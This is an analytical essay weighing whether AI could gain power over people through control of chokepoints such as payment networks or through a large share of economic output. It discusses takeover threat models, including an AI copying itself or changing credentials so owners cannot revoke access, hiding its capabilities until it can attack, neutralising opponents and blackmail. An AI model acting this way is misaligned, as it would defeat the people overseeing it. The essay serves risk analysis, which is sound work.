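# Control of chokepoints versus share of economic output as routes to AI leverage

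## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that systems could pursue aims their developers did not intend and gain enough power to do so against human opposition. Researchers who share this worry disagree about where the power would come from. Some hold that AI systems could not have power over humanity until they ran most of the economy. Others think that control of a few critical systems, such as communications, payments, computer networks and weapons, could be enough even while AI produced little of the world's output. The answer affects what people should watch, because economic statistics will give warning of AI's power if it follows output, but may not if it can come through control of a payment network.

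Two imagined worlds illustrate the difference between having a large share of economic output and controlling a chokepoint. In one, AI produces 60% of economic output, but people could replace any system it runs within a week. In the other, AI produces only 2%, but it runs the only working payment network, and there is no backup. If the AI in each world made a demand and threatened to stop work unless people agreed, in which world could they more safely refuse?

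By a rough calculation, refusal would cost less in the 60% world. Even if the whole economy stopped for that week, the loss would be about 2% of a year's output. In the 2% world, suppose that losing the payment network cut output by a third and that building a substitute took three months. Both figures are invented, but with them refusal would cost about 8% of a year's output, four times as much.

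The thought experiment assumes that the machines could be replaced within a week. Someone who thinks that power follows output will object that an economy in which machines do most of the work could never replace them that quickly, because too few people would still know how, and so the 60% world could not exist as described. The objection is fair, and the thought experiment does not answer it. It only separates size from replaceability, which may or may not go together in practice.

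### Leverage and chokepoints

Leverage is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, because refusing would leave them worse off. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) take nearly this notion of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl and turn it into a condition. The target of a threat gives in only if doing so leaves it no worse off than refusing and taking the punishment. Let D be what the target would lose by complying, and let C be its cost of refusal, meaning what it would lose if it rejected the demand and the other side cut it off. The target complies only when D is no greater than C, so C is the largest loss anyone can get it to accept. For example, a country that stands to lose $5 billion by refusing will not make a concession that costs it $6 billion.

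A chokepoint is a system or input that many others need, that one party controls almost entirely, and that nobody can soon replace. Clayton and colleagues give the example of the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing advanced computer chips. A threat to withhold them from China is effective only as long as China cannot buy or build a close substitute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is practically zero between a car's engine and its wheels, since extra wheels cannot make up for a missing engine.

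### Three things "power" can mean

An AI that could black out a city would have one kind of power, the power to hurt people. But the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that hurting someone gains nothing directly. A blackout does not make chips or repair a data centre, so it is useful to whoever causes it only if the prospect of it changes what people do.

Leverage is the power to make people obey. On Schelling's account, the victim has to understand what the other side wants, expect harm if he refuses, and believe that he will avoid it if he complies. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to cooperate. Complying must also be less bad for him than the harm, which is the same condition that Clayton and colleagues impose.

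In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who researches whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI. It means AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. If people still built and repaired the power stations, the systems would not meet the milestone, even if they were capable of doing that work, because nobody had yet put them in charge of it.

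Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra described a weaker milestone in which an AI population needs only a limited number of unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and go where the AI directs them. She thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee expects it much later.

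The difference between obedience and independence matters because, as Schelling observed, brute force can accomplish only what requires nobody's collaboration. An AI that needs people to mine quartz and keep the grid running has to persuade, pay or threaten them, while a self-sufficient AI does not. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, which would be obedience without independence.

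### Operating a system and controlling it

In the 2% world, saying that an AI "runs" the payment network could mean either that it operates the network or that it controls it. An AI operates a process when it does the work, but it controls the process only if the owner cannot revoke its access in time.

Suppose a bank's AI agents clear every payment. If the bank's engineers can withdraw the agents' credentials in a minute, and the agents need an hour to do serious damage, the bank controls the network, however little of the daily work its staff do. But if the agents have changed the credentials, or copied themselves on to machines the bank doesn't know about, the bank may still legally own everything and control none of it. "In time" therefore depends on how fast the owner can notice and act compared with how fast the harm would arrive.

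Being able to withdraw an AI's access is also different from being able to replace it. A bank might be able to shut its agents out at once but have no staff or other software to clear payments. It has kept control, but it can't clear payments without these agents. The agents could exploit that by refusing to work, much as strikers do, but they couldn't stop the bank from bringing in a substitute, so their leverage would last only until the bank found one. An AI that kept control of the payment network could obstruct the substitute too. The word "chokepoint" covers only cases where an AI has control and there is no replacement for it.

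### What GDP counts

Share of output is the fraction of an economy's value added that AI systems produce with little human labour. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures value added. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines GDP as the value of the goods and services that industry and government produce, less the value of those used up in production. Subtracting these inputs avoids counting a loaf of bread three times, as grain, flour and bread. Revenue is measured without subtracting inputs, and for most industries BEA treats it as a separate quantity, gross output.

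Common measures of AI can give very different figures. In a hypothetical example, an insurer pays an AI company $10 million a year to handle 80% of its claims, work that used to cost it $40 million in wages. The AI company spends $7 million of its fee on electricity and rented computers.

- The AI company's revenue from the contract is $10 million.
- AI's share of the claims-handling tasks is 80%.
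- The AI company's own value added is $3 million. The value added by AI could be anything from that to nearly $40 million, depending on how much of the insurer's $30 million saving, and of the computer owner's earnings, one credits to the software.

Of the three, revenue is the easiest to find. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported sales running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November at $50 billion on the same kind of annualised basis (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026), about $20 billion below what earlier reports had given (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because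 when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own cut (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). You and Bye also cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market in August, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy.

The share of tasks can mean the share that AI could do or the share that it actually does. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress uses the first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Actual use may lag far behind. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives only even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

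There is no official figure for AI's value added. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), three economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explain that the underlying US tables have no product category for AI alone, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade. The closest to an estimate is in *Measuring the AI Economy*, where Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it answers. They calculate that the island's GDP for the United States in 2025 would be about $250 billion, which is under 1% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. The estimate treats the training of new models as investment and leaves out gains like the insurer's saving, so it is not quite the share of output either,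 but it suggests that the current share is much closer to 2% than to 60%.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a given quality of AI output has fallen by about 94% a year. Valued at 2023 prices, their $250 billion becomes $31 trillion, about the size of the whole American economy. This doesn't mean that AI already does half the country's work, since the adjustment rests on benchmark scores, and they call the link between those scores and economic value uncertain. But it shows why AI's share of output has to be measured at current prices, and why that share can stay small while the work AI does grows enormously, as happened with computer chips for decades.

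The island also shows that an essential input can cost little relative to the output it supports. In 2025 the island spent about $12 billion on power, and its production was about $274 billion, all of which depended on that power.

### Takeoff and the point of no return

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having transformative ones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. It also cites a test from the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's test measures takeoff by output, so it is a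 good guide to power only if power follows output.

The point of no return is when people lose most of their ability to prevent a bad outcome from AI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this is the date to care about, and that it could come years before any AI governs anything. In one of his examples, a dangerous system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rival developers are about to release their own and won't be persuaded in time to stop. He allows that people may lose their influence gradually rather than on a single day.

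### The two views

The output view holds that AI must run most of the economy before it can hold power over people. Its argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems hold power over people only if people cannot afford to refuse them, or if the systems can do without people.
2. As long as people produce most of what they and the AI systems depend on, they can afford to refuse, and the systems cannot do without them.
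3. People go on producing most of it until AI systems, with little human labour, produce most of the economy's output, including their own chips, power and robots.

Therefore AI cannot hold power over people while its share of output is small.

The chokepoint view holds that control of a few critical systems could give AI leverage even while its share of economic output is small. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* makes the related argument that the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up.

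1. The cost of refusal limits what an AI can demand, and that cost can be large even where the AI's share of output is small.
2. Some systems account for little value added, yet their loss would cost a society far more than that, and nobody could soon replace them.
3. AI systems could come to control one or more of these chokepoints, and not merely operate them, while people still produced most of the output.
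4. They could hold on for long enough to turn a temporary threat into lasting power.

Therefore AI could hold power over people while its share of output is small.

Both arguments also assume, without support, that some AI systems have aims people do not want them to have, and that these systems can plan and act together. Systems without unwanted aims would make no demands that people would want to refuse. A system that cannot plan cannot prepare or time a threat. If one AI controls a payment network and another controls a power grid, they have joint leverage only if they cooperate. The dispute is over what such systems would need to control.

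## The argument that AI must first run most of the economy

People give three arguments that AI must first run most of the economy. The survival argument is that an AI that broke the human economy would lose its own electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have to automate their supply before it could turn on people. The timing argument is that AI able to seize power will arrive only after weaker AI has transformed the economy. The third argument is that output is itself a form of power, because whoever produces most of what states and people need comes to decide what those states and people do.

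### Surviving without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes what AI systems would have to do to survive without people. Just to keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace their power plants, chips and data centres. They could add copies for a while by making their code more efficient. To add more after that, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials when the old ones ran short and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. No AI can do all this today, so one that killed everyone now would also end its own existence.

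Cotra and Lee disagree about how long that protection will last. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In their conversation, Lee put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Neither forecast comes from a model, so the reasons behind them are worth examining.

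Lee first points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that poor software limits today's robots more than poor hands do, and she thinks software also held back self-driving cars more than hardware did. If she is right, the humanoid robots that factories already make by the thousand would become useful once AI could operate them properly.

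Lee also worries about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. While robots have these limits, a factory will usually do better with a simpler machine bolted to the floor and a person to carry parts to it and repair it.

Even with a good prototype, Lee would expect another ten to twenty years to pass before there were 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. Delivery robots are much simpler, yet they still aren't everywhere six years after he visited a company whose robots already worked well on pavements. Cotra would rather extrapolate from production once it starts doubling steadily, as people do with solar panels. Much then depends on how many robots are needed. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about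 20 million in total ten years from now, ignoring breakdowns. That might be enough for Cotra, who speaks of needing millions of bodies, but it is far short of Lee's 100 million.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine running, is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those jobs, since automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could do a new job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profit, because he expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly for when something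 breaks.

Cotra doesn't think everything depends on humanoid robots, because very capable AI might bypass much of today's industry by directing laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

In the meantime, people would still do the last 1% of many jobs, and Lee points out that this work is scattered around the world. Somebody has to be at the mine in Chile, and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to estimate this number and track it, because once it fell to thousands, an AI might manage with a small group it had coerced or won over, and so stop depending on humanity at large well before it was fully self-sufficient.

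The survival argument is sound within its limits, but it counts against extinction much more than against domination. An AI that needed ten million workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them decide anything. As Cotra recognises, it might rule while people still did its physical work. Its dependence on people would also give it only a motive for restraint. An AI that did not care about its own survival, or misjudged how much it needed people, could still wreck the economy it ran on.

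AI could be self-sufficient without running most of the economy. It would need mines, chip factories and power stations, but it could do without restaurants and schools. Korinek and McKelvey's imaginary AI island would still produce less than a tenth of what the American economy does even if making its own chips, power and everything else it needs multiplied its output by ten.

The tenfold figure is only a guess, and Clara Collier, who questioned Cotra and Lee, noted that it is hard to say where the AI's own supply chain would end, because chips and power depend on so many other industries. If the chain includes most of industry, the survival argument comes closer to the output view. But even a large share of output would not guarantee survival, since machines could do 99% of the work and still stop if nobody did the rest.

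### Weaker AI comes first

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and he predicts that takeoff will be slow in this sense. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a four-year doubling would be a sharp break with the past.

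In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano bases the prediction on two premises. The first is that a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, so the crude version comes first. The second is that a cruder AI would have almost as large an effect as the AI that everyone is worried about. If both are true, slightly weaker systems should already have remade the economy by the time any AI could seize power. He thinks the history of technology mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

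Part of the argument is about profit. In his original essay, Christiano imagined a developer raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and make enormous profits for six months.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* connects the test to AI's share of output. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is simply what people produce plus what AI produces. If people's output stays at 100 and AI's triples every year, the economy develops like this:

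| Year | AI output | Total output | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 4% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 10% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 25% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 75% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles in the fifth year alone. This barely counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from 1% of the economy to half of it in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy would come as AI output rose from half of human output to twice human output. The economy would have grown by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

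So today's figures don't refute Christiano, since AI's current share of output is roughly where the table begins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will become superhuman very quickly, went through Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He mainly disputed the premise that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect.

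Yudkowsky replied that some technologies have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, if each generation of neutrons produces 0.999 times as many in the next, the reaction dies away, and if it produces 1.001 times as many, the reaction grows. He thinks AI systems able to improve themselves could behave the same way, with a tiny difference in design making an enormous difference in what happens. He also says that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

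He also argued that rules and slow adoption would hold back AI's effect on output but not its ability to seize power. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little, because design is no longer the slow step. An AI that could build houses cheaply would still face the laws that stop people from building them now. Such laws would not hold back an AI that meant to kill people, because it would ignore them.

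Concealment could widen the gap further. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Astral Codex Ten argues that a system pretending to be weaker than it was would contribute less to growth, so economic output would look disappointing until shortly before the attack.

Much of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about chimpanzees. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spaceships, which suggests to Yudkowsky that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once. Christiano answers that evolution left easy improvements unmade because it was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering. He argues that AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they would not leave such improvements unmade. Yudkowsky replies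 that the human case still shows that such designs exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. This analogy with evolution probably can't settle the disagreement.

The point about adoption seems more damaging to Christiano because it holds even if AI improves smoothly. He expects AI of intermediate ability to take an intermediate time to deploy, but his test requires the economy to double before much better AI arrives, and there may not be time. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson gave a 25% chance that less than a year would separate AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks from AI able to do all of them, assuming the latter arrives by 2100. Those odds concern what AI could do, and actual use would come later. Davidson also expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so AI might improve fastest in an industry that has little effect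 on total output.

A lot therefore depends on whether AI can improve itself very far through software alone. An essay in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Cotra edits, describes both possibilities. On the fast view, AI systems that do AI research become vastly superhuman within months, and physical technology hardly changes until then. On the slow view, the same process needs automated chip factories and power plants, so people see physical changes before AI can do all of a scientist's work. Output should therefore rise first if the slow view is right, but it need not if the fast view is.

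The timing argument is a disputed forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Even if the forecast is correct, it does not show that AI gets its power from its share of output. Christiano thinks that even the cruder AI would almost certainly have provided a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world, if someone had introduced it in 2018, when AI's share of output was tiny. On his account, such a system would not provide that advantage later because the rest of the world would have comparable AI by then.

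### When output brings power

An AI with a large share of output might not need to attack anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy and the state without any AI planning it. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies and governments need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. According to the paper, this need keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want, perhaps more than voting does.

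AI would gradually weaken people's influence over the economy. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to rivals that handed decisions to faster, cheaper AI. As wages fell relative to the size of the economy, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. Strikes would achieve little because employers could use AI instead.

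The same thing could happen to governments. Suppose a state gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so strikers could demand a great deal. If taxes on AI companies' profits replaced most of that revenue and the workers' share fell to 10%, the state could put up with the strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Soldiers and police also check a government, because they can refuse orders or let it fall. Machines that did their work would remove that check.

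Redistribution would reduce poverty but wouldn't necessarily preserve people's power. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state, but it would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

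The comparison with oil also exposes a gap in the argument. Oil may free a government from depending on its taxpayers, but it is the government that gains power. Likewise, if AI produced most of the output and a few owners kept control of the AI, those owners would gain the power that workers lost. The AI systems themselves would gain it only if people handed over decisions and became unable to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push people to do this, and that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. That may well be right, but it is a separate claim from AI producing most of the output. They propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and also the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

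*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while people still did the jobs that Lee thinks robots will find hardest, they would keep some bargaining power. One part of the mechanism hardly depends on AI's share of output, because soldiers and police make up a small part of most economies and a government could automate them while people still did nearly everything else.

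Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks at a more direct way to turn output into domination. The research organisation asks what would happen if AI and robots could do all work, so that a country could spend its output on more labour and use that labour to produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got bigger, although most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. A simple equation for this kind of growth is

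Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. A larger Y₀ makes the bottom of the fraction shrink faster, so the bigger economy pulls away. For example, let one country start at 60 and another at 40. When the first has grown tenfold to 600, the second has reached only 100, and the leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%. By the time the leader reaches 6,000, its share is about 98%.

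A country that starts with less than half of world output could not outgrow the rest if the other countries traded with one another. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others would form a bloc three times its size and grow faster. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the US share above half. The leader would also have to replace what it now buys abroad. No country can make advanced chips entirely by itself, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. When output is doubling every year or faster, a government might accept that loss in return for lasting dominance.

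Copying is a bigger obstacle. Countries that are behind can use inventions that the leader had to discover for itself, and much of the physical production would happen outside the leading country. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading.

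A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying because, once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets they would need to leak. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided the others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Those are large exceptions, and Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. Even a fast-growing economy could lose to countries that withheld something it could not replace, at least until it learned to make its own.

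Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company may be a closer comparison than a country for a population of AI systems that acted together, since it is better coordinated and can more easily refuse trades that would help its rivals. A company that acquired $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital would have to double that stock every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion within nine months. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AI can do all human work, and it thinks the company would be unlikely to succeed. A later note calls success more plausible if AI software has already improved itself dramatically by then.

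Outgrowing everyone and gradual disempowerment are both ways a large share of output could be enough for power, given some further conditions. The output view depends on a different claim, that nobody with a small share could hold power, and neither argument gives that much support. Forethought calls military dominance an obvious route to world domination and offers economic growth as another.

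## The argument that a few critical systems are enough

Kokotajlo's case against the output view starts with timing. If people could lose control of AI before it had changed the economy much, AI would not have to run most of the economy first. He says less about how an AI would gain control of anything, and other writers have filled in that part.

### Two effects of one cause

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo doubted that fusion power, space mining or anything else besides AI would make the world economy grow much faster in the following twenty years. If growth does speed up, then, it will be because AI gained the necessary abilities some time earlier. A point of no return brought about by AI would also result from AI's abilities, so it could come before or after the faster growth.

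Each effect requires its own set of skills, and each follows those skills after its own delay. Let G be the date when AI has the skills to speed up growth and g the delay before growth responds. Let P be the date when AI has the skills to take control away from people and p the delay before it does. Growth comes first only if

G + g < P + p

Suppose AI gains the skills to speed up economic growth in 2030, but the economy takes six years to make use of them, so growth speeds up in 2036. AI gains the dangerous skills in 2033, three years after the useful ones, and people lose control in 2034, two years before growth speeds up. If the economy needed only two years to adapt, growth would speed up in 2032 and give people two years' warning. The dates are invented, but they show that the delays can determine whether growth speeds up before people lose control.

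Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects growth and loss of control to arrive at about the same time has to show that the skills behind each are closely related and that the delays are similar. In his view, if all the important skills come together, AI will go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth will probably speed up just after people lose control. If the skills come separately, the dangerous ones may come first.

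So far, the argument shows only that growth need not come first. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. To conclude that it will probably come before, we need a reason to expect p to be shorter than g, and he gives several.

### Why power might come sooner

One reason is that new abilities tend to appear first in AI systems that are very expensive to run. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant strategist, but no company would pay that to replace an office worker. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is clever enough to sideline its opponents, and people soon lose control. But it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so growth picks up only gradually and the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test.

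There could well be a period when such an AI can advise a faction but is too expensive to replace a workforce, though it would probably be short. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on benchmarks had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is a factor of 13 a year since 2023. At these rates, the cost of an AI that started at a million dollars a day would fall to $250 a day, roughly a worker's wage, in three to five years. If it started at $5,000 a day, this would take one or two years.

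Another reason is that factories take years to build. To speed up the whole economy, companies would have to design and test new products and robots, build plants to make them, and compete with established firms that had already paid for their equipment. Steam engines, dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation before they did much for productivity. Political and military struggles can end sooner. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo admits that many wars last longer, but he suspects that politics moves even faster than war.

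The point about factories is much weaker for office work. A software company can give all its customers a better model overnight, and they don't need a new building to use it. If AI could do most of what people do at a computer, growth might rise noticeably while the robot factories were still being built.

Kokotajlo also argues that an AI may not have to win a struggle, because delay helps it if it can neutralise the people who would stop it. In 2020 he described those people as a tiny group of researchers and others who wrote blog posts. If a developer's safety method failed without anyone realising, the resulting AI would only have to convince the people in charge that the method had worked, and plenty of respected people would already be telling them so. This would be much easier than automating industry, at least while few people in charge took the danger seriously.

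But an AI could neutralise its opponents without gaining the leverage to make anybody do anything. It would have gained time, which it might use to take over most of the economy, as in the output view. So Kokotajlo could be right that economic growth gives poor warning even if an AI must run most of the economy before it can rule. The chokepoint view also requires that an AI could control a critical system and use it as leverage.

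He also mentions ways powerful AI might hardly affect output. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market. Destruction may also be easier than growth. He estimates that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but that none could noticeably speed up the world economy. He suggests that an AI might threaten such a catastrophe as blackmail. The threat would give it leverage only under the conditions Schelling described, where the victims believe that complying will spare them.

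### The precedent of 1700

Kokotajlo thinks European expansion is a case of domination coming before growth. By 1700, on his account, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and used ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia to coerce many kingdoms they did not rule. Yet world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began in about 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. If the rest of the world passed a point of no return, it did so at least 150 years before economic statistics would have shown anything unusual.

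But the conquerors had a lot of help. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so only about one in a hundred of his soldiers were Spanish. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them as well. Cortés's reliance on allies makes the conquest less impressive militarily but perhaps more worrying as a precedent for AI, because a small force gained control by working through people who thought they were pursuing their own interests.

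The Portuguese had no advantage from disease in the Indian Ocean, yet Afonso de Albuquerque captured Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, two ports on narrow straits that carried much of the region's trade. This case is the closest match to the chokepoint view, and it also shows that controlling a chokepoint can bring only limited power. Portugal could tax and harass shipping, but it did not rule the large states inland.

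The conquerors could also draw on economies at home. Spain and Portugal committed only a small part of their strength to these expeditions, but they had made the ships, guns and armour, and they could send more men if an expedition failed. An AI that was not already self-sufficient would be in a much weaker position, because its electricity and chips would come from the people it was trying to dominate.

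Another problem with using the case against the output view is that Kokotajlo's evidence is about when growth sped up, while the output view is about who produces most of the output. World output can grow at its usual rate while one group already produces a good part of it, and the European powers together were not a negligible part of the world economy in 1700. Portugal alone was negligible, which is another reason to prefer the Indian Ocean as the example. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies and says this one is far from perfect. The analogy does at least count against the idea that a burst of growth has to come before a lasting change in who holds power.

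### More ways to be useful than to seize power

Probably the hardest objection to answer in Kokotajlo's argument is that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to bring about a point of no return. If abilities arrive in no particular order, useful ones should arrive first, and economic growth should pick up before AI can bring about such a point.

Kokotajlo replies that AI has to automate an unusually large fraction of the tasks people do before it speeds up the world economy, so one useful ability is not enough. He supposes that the fraction is 30%, and thinks that by the time AI reaches it, AI may well have automated enough tasks to make at least one route to power possible.

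The 30% is assumed for the sake of argument, and whether the reply works depends on how many different tasks a route to power requires. Suppose a route requires five tasks, and AI learns tasks in random order. When AI can do 30% of all tasks, the chance that it can do all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. There would have to be nearly 300 separate routes like this before at least one was more likely than not to be open, so on these assumptions the objection holds easily.

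AI does not learn tasks in random order, though. It learned to write, program and analyse documents long before it could do much plumbing. If all five tasks are computer work, and AI can do 80% of computer work by the time it can do 30% of all work, the chance that it can do all five rises to 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore much more convincing for hacking or political advice than for physical work. Even one in three may be too high, because someone seizing power has to beat opponents who are trying to stop them, unlike in most office work.

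It is hard to tell how close AI is to 30%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system fully automated 15.8% of the remote freelance projects in a test, up from 2.5% when the test first came out. Much of the economy's work is not remote, so the share of all tasks that AI can automate is presumably lower. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) uses a looser measure and finds that in about 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but using an AI for a task is far from having it do the whole task.

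### Control that people hand over

Even if the timing works out, an AI still has to get control of a critical system. People could give it control, it could break in, or it could act through people who already have control.

*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay giving one Machine Intelligence Research Institute writer's personal view, predicts that people will willingly hand over control to AI. Companies give AI more to do because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. Improvements like this soon become standard, and companies then build new systems assuming that AI will be part of them.

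The essay compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other does whatever its AI recommends. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. This is the same competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the author expects it to affect power grids, finance and the internet too. People would probably miss their chance to take back control, partly because they would not agree on shutting anything down.

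The trading example leaves out the consequences of mistakes. A firm that loses money on one bad trade in a thousand can carry on, but a grid operator whose AI blacks out a region once a year may lose its licence. Competition may also be weakest at chokepoints. A trading firm has hundreds of rivals, whereas the owner of the only payment network has none and can keep its checks without going out of business. It may still drop them to save money.

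The essay also partly supports the output view. Its author reasons that companies will put the most capable system to work everywhere, so a system able to threaten humanity will probably already be running many parts of the economy. AI would then have a visible economic role before it was dangerous. The support is only partial because a system can run something without adding much value, as the AI behind the payment network does in the 2% world.

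### Control by intrusion

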